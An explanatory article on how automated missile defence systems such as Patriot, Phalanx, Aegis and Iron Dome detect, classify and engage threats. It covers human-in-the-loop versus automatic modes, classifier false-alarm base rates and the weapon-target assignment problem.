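# Autonomy and self-improvement in automated missile defence systems

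## What is an automated missile defence system?

A missile defence system detects an incoming missile, rocket, shell or drone and fires at it before it arrives. Whatever the system fires, whether a guided missile or a burst of cannon shells, is called an interceptor. In an automated system, computers handle much of the process from detection to firing. Some systems can detect an object, select it as a target and fire without human approval. These weapons are common and have been in use for years. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, cites estimates that 89 states operate air defences and that more than 45 of them have about 2,000 ship-mounted close-in systems, the most common kind, between them.

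Most air defences consist of radars, a command module with computers and consoles, launchers, and interceptors. Patriot, the U.S. Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, is a convenient example because Army manuals describe how it works. Eighteen countries operate it, according to CSIS's *Patriot*, a reference page by a Washington think tank. A battery has one radar, a control station on a truck, generators and several launchers. In the early version, described in the Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the control station is the only part with people in it during a battle. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles, and a third soldier looks after the radios.

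### One missile, step by step

Suppose a short-range ballistic missile is falling towards an airfield that a Patriot battery protects. People made some of the decisions hours or days earlier. The crew has turned the radar to face the likely threat (the antenna does not rotate in use; the computer steers the beam electronically). Commanders have issued rules of engagement, which set out what the crew may fire at and when. Bode and Watts write that air defence computers also hold approved engagement zones, which take account of the flight paths of civil and friendly military aircraft.

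The radar searches its assigned volume of sky. When it picks up the missile, the computer opens a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, speed and course that it corrects with each new echo. The operators in the control station don't have to do anything at this stage, but they see a new symbol on their screens.

The system or its crew must next classify the object (decide what it is) and identify it (decide whose it is). Classification relies largely on how the object moves, since a ballistic missile comes down faster and more steeply than an aircraft flies. Identification relies partly on a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer with a code. Patriot then labels the track as friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown or hostile. People can add a lot here because they may know things that radar can't measure, such as that a damaged jet is on its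 way home. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes the human role in this step as applying outside information and context. The crew can also take over identification entirely, since Patriot has both automatic and manual identification modes, which the Army lists separately from the firing modes.

The computer next works out which tracks threaten what the battery defends, and in what order to engage them. The order matters a great deal when thirty missiles arrive at once, because a full battery of the 1987 pattern had only 32 interceptors ready to fire (eight launchers with four each). The operators check the proposed target against the rules of engagement.

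The mode determines who gives the command to fire. After that, the launch is automatic. The control station sends guidance data to a launcher, the launcher counts down and loads the data into the interceptor's memory, and the radar picks up the interceptor once it is in the air. In the 1987 version, a ground computer worked out the interceptor's course. Near the target, the radar illuminated the target, the interceptor relayed the reflection it received to the ground, and the computer repeatedly sent back steering corrections until the interceptor met the target. The newer PAC-3 interceptor switches on its own seeker as it closes in and destroys the target by hitting it. According to Hawley, the operators can still abort an interceptor in flight, which helps if they notice a problem in time.

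Last, the system evaluates and records the result. The full series of steps is called the engagement sequence. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), a paper by a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, uses the military's term for it, the "kill chain".

The 1987 manual describes Patriot as a weapon against aircraft. Patriot first gained a limited ability to hit ballistic missiles through upgrades that began in 1988. The steps for engaging a missile are much the same, but there is so much less time for them that Hawley thinks the details of the process rule out direct human participation.

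### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

Computers run most of this sequence in either mode, but the mode determines what happens if the operators do nothing. In semi-automatic mode Patriot prepares the engagement and holds fire until a human authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a human stops it. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, a later manual, the same software judges which tracks are hostile and ranks them. The operators see the results on their screens and can override any automatic decision. In 1987 the Army described their job in automatic mode as mainly monitoring, and left the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedures.

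Writers on autonomous weapons describe the same difference with the picture of a control loop. A human in the loop must approve each engagement. A human on the loop supervises the system and can stop it. So a Patriot crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, and it can move from one to the other during a single shift. (If nobody is in a position to intervene at all, the usual phrase is "out of the loop".)

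Bode and Watts, following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, distinguish five levels of control, and they place a person who approves a target chosen by the software *on* the loop. To be in the loop on their scale, a person has to deliberate about the target, or at least pick it from a list. They worry that when an attack leaves only seconds to respond, approving the computer's recommendation becomes, in effect, a veto with a time limit. That is a fair concern about what an approval is worth, but it makes the category depend on how hurried the operator was, which is hard to establish even afterwards. Hawley classifies systems by what the machine does when nobody answers, which anyone can check from the mode switch. Bode and Watts use the same test themselves when they describe the firing step.

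### Automation, autonomy and learning

An automated system follows fixed rules, so someone who knew the rules and the inputs could predict what it would do. In the sense that matters most in debates about weapons, an autonomous system selects and engages targets without further human input once someone switches it on. The official US definition is close to this.

A system can be both automated and autonomous, depending on how the terms are defined. In automatic mode, Phalanx, the American rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles at the last moment, is automated in the sense that it follows fixed rules. It is also autonomous in the sense that it selects and engages targets without further input. A good part of the disagreement over whether missile defences are "autonomous weapons" is about which definition to apply.

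Engineers have tried to distinguish "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" by how sophisticated the machine is. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes an automatic machine as one that follows a set procedure, and automated and autonomous machines as ones that can cope with variations in their surroundings. It calls the boundary between the last two contentious. Bode and Watts draw that boundary by the role of the sensors. An automated function runs through a predetermined sequence, whereas in an autonomous one the sensor readings determine which of several programmed actions comes next. By that standard, even a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous. British Ministry of Defence doctrine of 2011 and 2017 was much stricter, requiring an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and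 direction", which no ship gun does. Yet *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, counts the ship gun Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper as early autonomous weapons, because a sensor reading can trigger the use of force.

Bode and Watts observe that "automated" suggests tighter human control, so a government that wants to keep a weapon out of a future treaty has a reason to prefer the word. They also quote a complaint, printed in a House of Lords report, that arms firms emphasise autonomy in their marketing but downplay it before the United Nations.

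SIPRI avoids the dispute by asking which functions a system can perform without a human, such as tracking, identifying and firing, instead of classifying the whole weapon. This seems right for missile defence. Patriot has separate switches for identification and engagement, so a single label for the whole system would hide which of these functions is automated.

A system can fire automatically without being able to learn. SIPRI quotes a textbook definition by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, under which a machine learns when it changes its structure, program or data in a way that improves its expected future performance. Programmers can instead write the rules for firing by hand (if a track is fast enough, close enough and heading this way, engage it), and the system can apply them unchanged for decades. As late as 2017, SIPRI found that the use of machine learning in weapons had not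 gone beyond experimental research. If that is correct, the air defences that had fired automatically until then, including Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, followed rules they could not revise. Their behaviour would have changed only when engineers released new software or operators changed a setting.

The Patriot of 1987 already monitored itself. It checked its own radar, shut down the transmitter after a major fault and kept a record of each engagement. Self-monitoring is not learning, because it can go on for years without changing how the system treats its next target. A system that learns may do so offline, in a training phase before engineers release the result, or online, while it is in use. SIPRI worries that a fielded weapon that learns online might learn something nobody intended.

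### Layers of defence

How much of the engagement sequence a military automates depends a good deal on how far away it intercepts the threat, because a greater distance leaves more time to respond.

The innermost layer at sea consists of close-in weapon systems such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper, most of which are guns with their own radar. Phalanx is effective to about two kilometres, a distance that a missile flying at the speed of sound covers in roughly six seconds. Active protection systems on tanks have an even shorter range and intercept anti-tank rockets just short of the vehicle. SIPRI identified 17 models of these and found that every one was designed to run the entire process without human input, because there is no time to consult an operator.

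Short-range rocket defence covers a town or a base. Israel's Iron Dome is the best-known example, and some armies use land versions of the ship guns for the same purpose. Theatre missile defence protects a larger area, such as a region where an army is fighting. Patriot belongs to this layer and engages aircraft, drones, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. The outermost layer defends against intercontinental missiles, whose warheads travel through space for much of their flight. Defenders in this layer have minutes to respond, compared with seconds for a ship's crew.

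Layers of missile defence differ in the risk of misidentification as well as in the time available. Hawley compares Patriot with Safeguard, an American defence of the early 1970s against intercontinental missiles, which was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war. He considers near-complete automation a reasonable choice for Safeguard. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace shared with friendly jets and other traffic, where the chance of mistaking one object for another is considerably greater. If he is right, a human does not necessarily add most in the layer with the most time. Deciding how much to automate looks hardest in the middle layers, because they are crowded and engagements there are still fairly fast.

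The boundaries between layers are loose. Bode and Watts sort their 28 systems into close-in, area and ballistic missile defences, but concede that several would fit in more than one group. The layers also work together. A ship may fire long-range missiles first and use its guns against whatever gets through, and a battery may receive tracks from distant radars. Software and staff both take part in battle management, which means combining this data and assigning each threat to a weapon.

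### Early history

During the Second World War, according to Bode and Watts, the U.S. Navy developed computers to help calculate the distance and trajectory of attacking aircraft, though gunners still followed the aircraft by hand. According to Work, the American move to automate larger air defence systems began with the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and continued with the fear of atomic attack by bombers. To defend against the bombers, the United States built SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which directed the air defence of the continental United States from the late 1950s. SAGE generated tracks from the reports of radars around the edge of the country and showed its operators which defences were in range to intercept. The operators gave the orders, though SAGE could later send updates straight to the firing units with no human in between. In 1956 the Navy began developing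 a smaller version, the Naval Tactical Data System, to defend its task forces. Safeguard gave the computer a larger role. Once humans had given the go-ahead, in Hawley's words, "the computer fought the air battle". Phalanx followed at the end of the 1970s, and in the 1980s the Navy introduced Aegis, the combat system that runs the air and missile defence of its larger warships. The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard. The Army initially told its crews not to use that mode.

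## What can the systems in service do without a human decision?

Several systems in service can run the whole engagement sequence against missiles on their own. It is harder to establish how often crews use the automatic modes, because armed forces keep their settings secret and much of the public information comes from the companies that sell the weapons.

### Guns on ships and on land

Phalanx is the best documented case. The gun "automatically detects, evaluates, tracks, engages and performs kill assessment" against anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft, according to the U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021). Kill assessment means checking whether the target is destroyed. The Navy teaches its technicians that Phalanx has two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer picks the target, opens fire and judges the result. In manual mode, it does the same work up to the shot, then displays a recommendation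 to fire, and an operator fires the gun.

The operator can manually stop the gun during an automatic engagement but can't recall shells already in the air, whereas a Patriot crew can abort an interceptor in flight. At 4,500 rounds a minute, the gun would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds, so the operator has little time to intervene.

The Navy says Phalanx can automatically engage fast aircraft as well as missiles. Phalanx reportedly has no equipment for exchanging identification codes with aircraft, so its software might not distinguish a friendly jet flying fast towards the ship from an attacker. The crew therefore has to protect friendly pilots mainly by controlling when the gun is in automatic mode and where aircraft fly. The current version adds a camera for use against drones, helicopters and small boats, and an operator can use it to identify a target by eye. The Navy's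 description of automatic engagement doesn't mention these slower targets, so it is unclear whether the gun would fire at them without an operator's command.

Someone also has to switch the automatic mode on. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark*, whose crew expected no attack and had left Phalanx on standby. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died.

The Navy calls Phalanx the only close-in weapon in service that can do all of this autonomously, but this seems inconsistent with what others report about Goalkeeper. Bode and Watts report that Goalkeeper takes around six seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode, and they give about the same figure for the French Crotale, the British Rapier and two Russian systems. These reported figures don't come from tests that outsiders could observe. If they are roughly right, an operator would have about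 six seconds to notice the target, assess it and stop a mistaken shot.

Armies also use this kind of gun on land. NAVSEA, which buys and maintains the U.S. Navy's ships and their weapons, says the Navy adapted Phalanx for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar defence (C-RAM). The U.S. Army asked for such a defence in 2004 and had it in Iraq in 2005. Shells that miss could fall on the people the gun protects, so C-RAM fires shells that self-destruct in the air.

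British official statements about Phalanx seem to conflict. Military doctrine, as Bode and Watts quote it, describes Phalanx in automatic mode destroying incoming rockets within "very limited parameters". Yet Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the Ministry of Defence in 2014, told Parliament that a human has to authorise the release of weapons even with Phalanx. Both statements could be true if the ministry counts switching on automatic mode as the authorisation, or if British crews never use that mode. His answer doesn't make clear which explanation is right. Under the first, the operator could only veto firing once the mode was on.

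MANTIS, a German system for protecting military camps, links several 35 mm guns to one control station. People usually describe it as highly automated, and MBDA, a European missile maker, advertises its SAMP/T air defence system in the same words. The phrase is not much help in working out what an operator does, because it fits both a system that fires by itself and one that aims and then waits for approval.

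### Aegis

Aegis directs the missiles of American cruisers and destroyers against aircraft, cruise missiles and, since an upgrade in 2005, ballistic missiles. The U.S. Navy describes it as a "total weapon system, from detection to kill". Bode and Watts report that it can run in automatic mode in certain circumstances.

The crew of an Aegis ship writes rules in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine. Each rule describes a kind of track, for example by its speed, height and direction, and sets how much of the engagement the computer may carry out on its own. At the lower settings, operators run the engagement themselves or approve a shot that the system has prepared. At the highest setting, known as Auto-Special, the system fires at any track that meets the conditions unless someone stops it.

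A crew can set rules that leave low, fast missiles to the computer and reserve decisions about aircraft for the crew. Humans therefore decide more than the word "automatic" suggests, though they make many of those decisions before the attack. An officer who writes a rule in advance has time to think about it but can't know exactly what the system will detect.

### Patriot and the logic it took from Safeguard

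A Patriot crew's role depends heavily on whether the target is a missile or an aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, the crew plays a real part in engaging aircraft. Ballistic missiles leave too little time for that, and crews first used automatic mode against them in the 1991 Gulf War, according to Hawley. He also mentions batteries in an automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, which suggests that a crew can let the system fire at missiles while keeping the approval step for aircraft.

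This separation depends on the software classifying targets correctly. If it labels an aircraft as a missile, the system applies the rules for missiles and skips the approval step that should have protected the pilot.

A person can still prevent a launch in other ways. Crews can put their launchers on standby, so that the computer goes on selecting targets but has nothing to fire. American commanders did this during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, after a Patriot shot down a friendly jet, because they wanted a second look before any launch. After a second friendly jet was shot down, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot. He doubts this is practical against ballistic missiles, since there is often too little time to ask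 permission.

He wants an option between approving every shot and letting the system run. He describes automatic mode as "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", in which operators can stop the software but have few chances to influence how it handles an engagement.

The automatic mode's origin in Safeguard helps to explain this. Anyone who writes rules for firing has to weigh the risk of letting a real threat through against the risk of firing at something harmless. For Safeguard, letting a threat through could mean a nuclear explosion on American soil, while firing at something harmless would usually waste an interceptor. There was also very little at the edge of space to hit by mistake. Under those conditions, it made sense to write rules that let the system fire readily.

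Patriot operates in airspace that friendly aircraft also use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for an attacking missile. In a war in which friendly aircraft cross Patriot's coverage 20,000 times, this error would lead to about two shots at friendly crews, and each could kill someone. The same software would never make this error in near-empty space, because there would be no friendly aircraft to misidentify.

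Hawley calls the software "brittle" because it handles clear cases well but unusual or ambiguous ones badly. That leaves the difficult cases to the operators, who need time and experience to deal with them. His early studies of Patriot supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. Hawley says the designers included it anyway because it was available from Safeguard and because a mostly automated defence might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

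The claim that the logic came from Safeguard rests on one engineer's remark to Hawley and would be stronger with a design document to confirm it. The argument about crowded airspace doesn't depend on that claim, because it would apply to any rules that suited a nearly empty sky. The argument is weaker for ballistic missiles than for aircraft, because a falling missile is much more like Safeguard's target, but Patriot has to deal with both in the same airspace.

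Other descriptions of Patriot depend on which mode the writer has in mind. In 2005 its manufacturer, Raytheon, advertised "automated operations" with a human override. CSIS calls Patriot nearly autonomous, with a human needed only for the final decision to launch, but this is a fair description only of the semi-automatic mode.

### Iron Dome and the US ground-based defence

Iron Dome fires only at rockets that its software predicts will land somewhere worth protecting, so the software has already ruled out the other rockets before an operator considers a shot. Human Rights Watch examined Iron Dome and Phalanx in 2012 and wrote that human involvement, where it existed at all, was limited to "accepting or overriding the computer's plan of action" within seconds.

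The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, took a milder view of the same two systems in 2020. It thought they seemed to stay within meaningful human control, since they work within tight limits, target munitions and give operators a chance to override them. The two groups describe the operator's job in much the same way but disagree about whether it is enough. The type of target matters for Iron Dome because a rocket has nobody in it, so a mistaken shot at a rocket is much less serious than one at an aircraft.

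The American ground-based defence against intercontinental missiles keeps its interceptors in silos in Alaska and California. Officials have said publicly that software combines data from radars and satellites and works out where an interceptor could meet the warhead, and that a crew of soldiers authorises the launch. The last part of the flight is automatic. A device called a kill vehicle separates from its rocket in space, uses its own sensor to find the warhead and steers into it. No aircraft fly at that height, so the kill vehicle can't mistake one for a warhead.

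Details about such systems are scarce. Bode and Watts left out A-135, the Russian defence against ballistic missiles, because they found almost nothing in open sources about how automated it is. The American ground-based system is not in their catalogue either.

The table gives the most automatic mode that public sources describe. A crew may be using a more restrictive one on any given day.

| System | Threat | Most automatic mode | Human role | Basis |
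|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Anti-ship missiles, fast aircraft | Whole sequence, including firing | Selects the mode; can break off | Official documents |
| Goalkeeper | Anti-ship missiles, aircraft | Whole sequence, in about six seconds | Selects the mode; can break off | Independent study using open sources, including makers' claims |
| C-RAM (land Phalanx) | Rockets, shells, mortar rounds | Fires within preset limits | Veto, or approval according to a British minister | Official statements that are hard to reconcile |
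| MANTIS | Rockets, shells, mortar rounds | "Highly automated"; unclear whether it fires without approval | Unclear | Unofficial descriptions |
| Aegis | Aircraft, cruise and ballistic missiles | Fires at tracks that meet preset rules | Writes the rules; can stop a shot | Official description of the whole system; other accounts of the modes |
| Patriot | Aircraft, drones, cruise and ballistic missiles | Fires unless a human stops it | Approves shots in semi-automatic mode; can abort in flight | Army manuals and a former Army psychologist |
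| Iron Dome | Rockets, shells | Selects targets and prepares the shot | Accepts or overrides within seconds | Campaign groups' accounts |
| US ground-based defence | Intercontinental missiles | Plans the interception; steers after launch | Authorises the launch | General public descriptions; little on modes |

### The Bode and Watts catalogue

The catalogue that Bode and Watts published in 2021 is one of the more detailed public sources on systems outside the United States. They followed individual systems through their upgrades to see whether the operator's role had shrunk over time. Earlier surveys covered more weapons in less depth. SIPRI's dataset has 381 entries, of which 56 are air defences. Heather Roff scored 284 weapon systems from the five largest arms exporters on 18 capabilities, such as homing and target identification, but her university has since taken the dataset offline.

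Their 28 systems comprise eleven close-in weapons, eleven area defences and six defences against ballistic missiles. At least sixty states have operated them. They recorded details of each system, including its history, range, upgrades and automated functions. Where they could, they added two rough measures of human control: the time from detection to engagement in automatic mode, and the number of targets the system can track or engage at once. An operator can give less thought to each target when there is less time or there are more targets.

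The S-400, a Russian long-range air defence system, reportedly responds in nine to ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. An operator who spent only two seconds on each of those targets would need more than a minute, so it is reasonable to let the system act without a human decision on each one. Designers of an Indian ballistic missile defence system have said that a human needs to intervene only to abort an interception. Israel's Arrow can also run in automatic mode in certain circumstances.

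Bode and Watts conclude that the general trend is towards less human control over some targeting decisions, with no sudden jump to autonomy. A wave of close-in weapons that could fire automatically entered service between 1978 and 1980 in response to missiles that flew low over the sea, and modernised versions are still in use. Area defences have changed more gradually, through successive upgrades, and the public evidence about them has more gaps.

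The catalogue is better evidence that systems have become more capable than that people have less control. Many entries rely on marketing from manufacturers and press releases from defence ministries, which are unlikely to publicise failed tests, and the catalogue describes its entries as more indicative than definite. It also notes that rules of engagement are secret and change with the conflict, so a system may have an automatic mode that its crews seldom use. The selection deliberately includes systems that had shot down airliners and others that campaigners considered unproblematic. This makes it suitable for close study of individual cases, but not for estimating how common a feature is across all air defences.

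An upgrade can also give an operator more information. Thales, which makes Crotale, says the system's infrared camera lets the crew see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. If this is true, the crew can check for itself what it previously had to take from the radar.

### Port Shuaiba

Every automatic mode depends on a sensor detecting the threat. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone struck an American command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial harbour in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding dozens. The Army's investigation, which became public in December, found that neither radar nor any other defensive measure had detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded, according to *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, an ABC News story carried by the radio station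 KJLH.

The soldiers at Port Shuaiba had spent the morning in bunkers. *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Straits Times, reports that loudspeakers announced the all-clear at about 9.38 and that the drone came through the roof roughly 20 minutes later. Survivors told investigators that they heard an unusual sound for about ten seconds before the impact. That is longer than the response time that Bode and Watts give for Goalkeeper, but that response begins when a sensor detects the target. No sensor detected this drone, so there was no track for software to classify or an operator to approve.

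There are two explanations for why air defences did not stop the drone. *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (Anews, 2026), which relays reporting by *The Washington Post*, says that the drone was a jet-powered Shahed that dived vertically onto the building, and that military briefers told the troops' families it used new technology that was "undetectable" at the time. Soldiers at the port put more weight on the lack of defences. One told investigators that he knew of no air defence there, and another said the Army's regional command had told them that counter-drone equipment for the site was not a priority. The Associated Press had earlier reported that the port's only American air cover was a Patriot system near another base, and that this system was ill-equipped to shoot down drones.

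The Army maintains that all its bases and installations in Kuwait had layered defences against ballistic missiles and drones, and that American and allied forces intercepted most of what Iran fired in an attack of hundreds of ballistic missiles and thousands of drones. This could be true of Kuwait as a whole even if the port itself had very little. The Army blanked out more than 50 of the report's nearly 400 pages, and the parts that reporters have described don't establish whether the drone evaded a suitable sensor or flew through a gap in coverage. The answer matters for deciding what to buy but not for the question of automatic firing, because a battery in automatic mode would have had nothing to fire at in either case.

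Something similar probably happened in January 2024, when a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* reports the military's first assessment that the drone had probably flown too low to be detected. The base had electronic jammers but no weapon that could shoot a drone down. Earlier detection might have given the soldiers time to try the jammers and take cover, but an automatic firing mode would have had no interceptor to launch.

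## How does the software decide what to shoot at?

Once a radar has detected an object, the software must work out what the object is, whether it threatens anything worth defending, and which interceptor, if any, to fire at it. People write most of the rules for these decisions in advance, as with the doctrine on an Aegis ship. Feldman, Dant and Massey report in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) that a board of officers and senior enlisted crew prepares that doctrine before each deployment, and that the captain can then activate it.

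### Telling a missile from an aircraft

The simplest classification rules compare a track's speed, height and path with thresholds, such as a speed that no aircraft reaches.

Ballistic missiles are the easiest threat to recognise this way. After the engines stop, gravity and air resistance determine almost everything about the path. If we ignore air resistance, a missile with a range of 300 km is travelling at about 1.7 km per second when its engines stop and reaches a peak height of about 75 km. An airliner cruises at about 0.25 km per second at a height of about 11 km. These differences in speed and height are so large that a short period of good tracking is usually enough to distinguish the two.

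An object's path shows that it is falling freely, but not what it contains. In space, where there is no air to slow lighter objects, an empty rocket stage or a decoy can follow much the same path as a warhead. Some missiles also manoeuvre on the way down, making their paths harder to predict.

Aircraft are harder to judge because a pilot can change course at any moment, so the current path is weak evidence of what the pilot intends. A jet descending towards an air base could produce the same radar measurements whether it is coming home or about to bomb the base. Cruise missiles and drones add to the problem because many fly at the same speeds and heights as aircraft.

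A correct coded reply to the radio challenge is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The equipment can fail, a crew can load the wrong code, and civil airliners don't carry military codes. A rule that counts silence as a sign of hostility therefore makes a friendly aircraft with a broken radio look more like a target, and air defences have killed friendly pilots after misidentifying them.

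Some systems also have cameras. It is hard to write thresholds for what a drone looks like, so engineers can instead train a model on labelled images. Feldman and colleagues note that small, deliberate changes to an image can make such a model misclassify it, and they show someone fooling an image classifier by wearing a picture. They also warn that a military model adapted from a public one would probably keep the public model's weaknesses, which an enemy could look for by downloading the original. A ballistic path is much harder to disguise, because the missile has to follow it to reach its target.

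### Why an accurate classifier still gives false alarms

Suppose a defence system tracks 10,000 harmless objects and 10 missiles. Its software correctly flags 99% of the missiles and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless objects. These numbers are invented, because armed forces keep the real ones secret. On average, the software raises 9.9 true alarms and 10 false ones. It classifies about 99.9% of the tracks correctly, yet an alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true.

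This happens because harmless objects are a thousand times more common than missiles, so even a tiny error rate among them produces as many alarms as the missiles do. The base rate is the share of real threats among all the tracks. With 1,000 missiles among the same 10,000 harmless objects, 99% of the alarms would be true, and with only one missile, about 9% would be. The software and its settings are the same in all three cases, so nobody can say how far to trust an alarm without some idea of how likely an attack is. A crew may get that idea from intelligence reports, but can't get it from the radar.

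Engineers can make the threshold stricter, but the software will then miss more missiles. If a stricter setting cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% and the detection rate to 95%, the original example would produce one false alarm for 9.5 correct detections. That ratio is far better, but the software would miss half a missile on average instead of a tenth of one.

A second sensor can help more than a stricter threshold if its errors have different causes from the first sensor's. If it wrongly confirmed only 1% of false alarms, ten false alarms would fall to about 0.1. It would help much less if both sensors tended to make the same mistakes. For example, two radars that both count a missing radio reply as a sign of a threat will both flag the same friendly jet when it fails to reply.

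### Iron Dome's filter

Iron Dome ignores rockets it has recognised if they are heading for open ground. *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System* (Block, 2017) describes a prediction of the population density in the area where the rocket is headed, followed by a decision on whether to launch an interceptor.

The prediction is possible because an unguided rocket can't steer. Suppose the radar detects a rocket at the top of its path, 5 km up and moving horizontally at 300 metres per second. If we again ignore air resistance, it will fall for about 32 seconds and land about 9.6 km further on. Real software has to allow for air resistance, which shortens the path, and for measurement errors. An error of 3 metres per second in the speed would move the predicted impact by about 100 metres, which could place it in a street instead of a field.

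Tracking a rocket for longer makes the predicted impact point more precise but leaves less time to intercept. The designers therefore have to choose how close to a populated area a predicted impact may be before the system fires. A wider margin lets fewer rockets hit houses but wastes more interceptors. The system also relies on its map of populated areas, so it could ignore a rocket heading for a field where people are camping unless someone had marked the field as occupied.

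This filter makes the defence's interceptors last longer. Each Iron Dome launcher holds up to 20. If attackers fired 60 rockets and 40 were heading for open ground, one full launcher would have an interceptor for each of the remaining 20. Block cites an Israeli analyst, Yiftah Shapir, who says that the system can no longer respond beyond a certain number of rockets, which is confidential. With the filter, attackers need more rockets to reach that limit, unless they can aim well enough that none head for open ground.

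The filter also makes success rates hard to interpret. The best reported figures, which Block describes as claims, are 84% for Israel's 2012 campaign in Gaza and 91.3% for 2014. If 100 rockets arrive and the system ignores 70 and destroys 27 of the other 30, it has intercepted 90% of the rockets it engaged but 27% of all those fired. Neither percentage shows how well the filter worked, which depends on whether the 70 ignored rockets landed in open ground.

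This method suits rockets and shells. It would be much less reliable against a cruise missile or a drone, which can fly past a town and turn back.

### Assigning interceptors to threats

When there are several threats, the software also has to divide a limited number of interceptors among them. Researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem and have worked on it since the 1950s. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the standard form:

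$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here V is the value of threat j, which for a defender means the damage it would do if it got through. The kill probability p is the chance that one interceptor of type i destroys that threat, and x is the number of such interceptors that the software assigns to it. For each threat, the formula multiplies the chances that each interceptor misses to get the chance that the threat survives. It then multiplies this by the threat's value and adds up the results for all threats. The only constraint in the basic version is that the software can't assign more interceptors than the defence has.

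Suppose a defence has three interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.7, and faces two threats worth 10 and 6. If it fires two interceptors at the first threat and one at the second, the expected loss is 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.7. If it fires one at the first and two at the second, the expected loss is 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 3.54. The table shows all four ways to use the three interceptors. Its last column shows what the software would calculate if it wrongly valued the first threat at 3.

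| Interceptors at first threat | Interceptors at second threat | True expected loss | Loss calculated with the wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6.27 | 6.08 |
| 2 | 1 | **2.70** | 2.07 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.54 | **1.44** |
| 0 | 3 | 10.16 | 3.16 |

With the wrong value, the software picks the 1-2 split. That split is optimal for the value it was given, but the true expected loss is 3.54, about 31% more than necessary. The calculated loss is only 1.44, so the crew cannot tell from the output that anything is wrong.

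Some errors matter less. In this example, the third interceptor should go to whichever threat is worth more, so valuing the first threat at 7 instead of 10 would not change the assignment, but any value below 6 would.

A classification error can do far more harm. If the first threat on the list is really a friendly jet, the formula's best assignment sends two interceptors at it, with a 91% chance of destroying it. The formula includes no check on whether the listed objects are threats, so improving the optimiser would make the defence better at shooting down everything on the list, including the jet.

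The formula also assumes that interceptors miss independently of each other, which may be optimistic. If the first interceptor misses because the track is slightly wrong or because the enemy is jamming the radar, the second may well miss for the same reason. In the extreme case where two interceptors fired at one threat always hit or miss together, the second adds nothing, and both the 2-1 and the 1-2 split have an expected loss of 4.8.

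Before an attack, people also have to choose what the software should optimise. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) sets out several versions of the problem. One adds the cost of the interceptors. In the example, the third interceptor reduces the expected loss by 2.1, so the software would not fire it if doing so cost more than that. Another version sets a minimum chance of destroying particular threats. If commanders required at least a 90% chance of stopping the second threat, the software would have to choose the 1-2 split, even if every value were correct. A third version maximises the chance of destroying every threat, and on that measure the two splits are equally good, at about 64%.

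### Why exact solutions can be slow

A person can check every option by hand when there are two threats and three identical interceptors, but the number of options grows very quickly when the interceptors differ in type or position. If each of 20 interceptors can go to any of 20 threats, there are about 10²⁶ possible assignments. A computer checking a billion per second would need more than three billion years to check them all.

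Good methods can rule out large groups of assignments at once, so they don't have to check every one. But researchers proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete. In practice, this means no known method always finds the best answer and is guaranteed to stay reasonably fast as the numbers grow.

That describes the worst case, and typical cases have become much easier to solve. In 2003, Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no existing exact method could solve even problems with 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own methods solved problems with up to 80 of each exactly, and found nearly optimal answers for 200 of each within a few seconds. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) report exact solutions in seconds to problems that used to take hours, and say that their method scales to 10,000 weapons and targets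 on a laptop. A battery with 32 interceptors ready to fire poses a much smaller problem. The problem is easier still if the interceptors are identical, because the software can find the best assignment by allocating them one at a time, each to the threat where it reduces the expected loss most.

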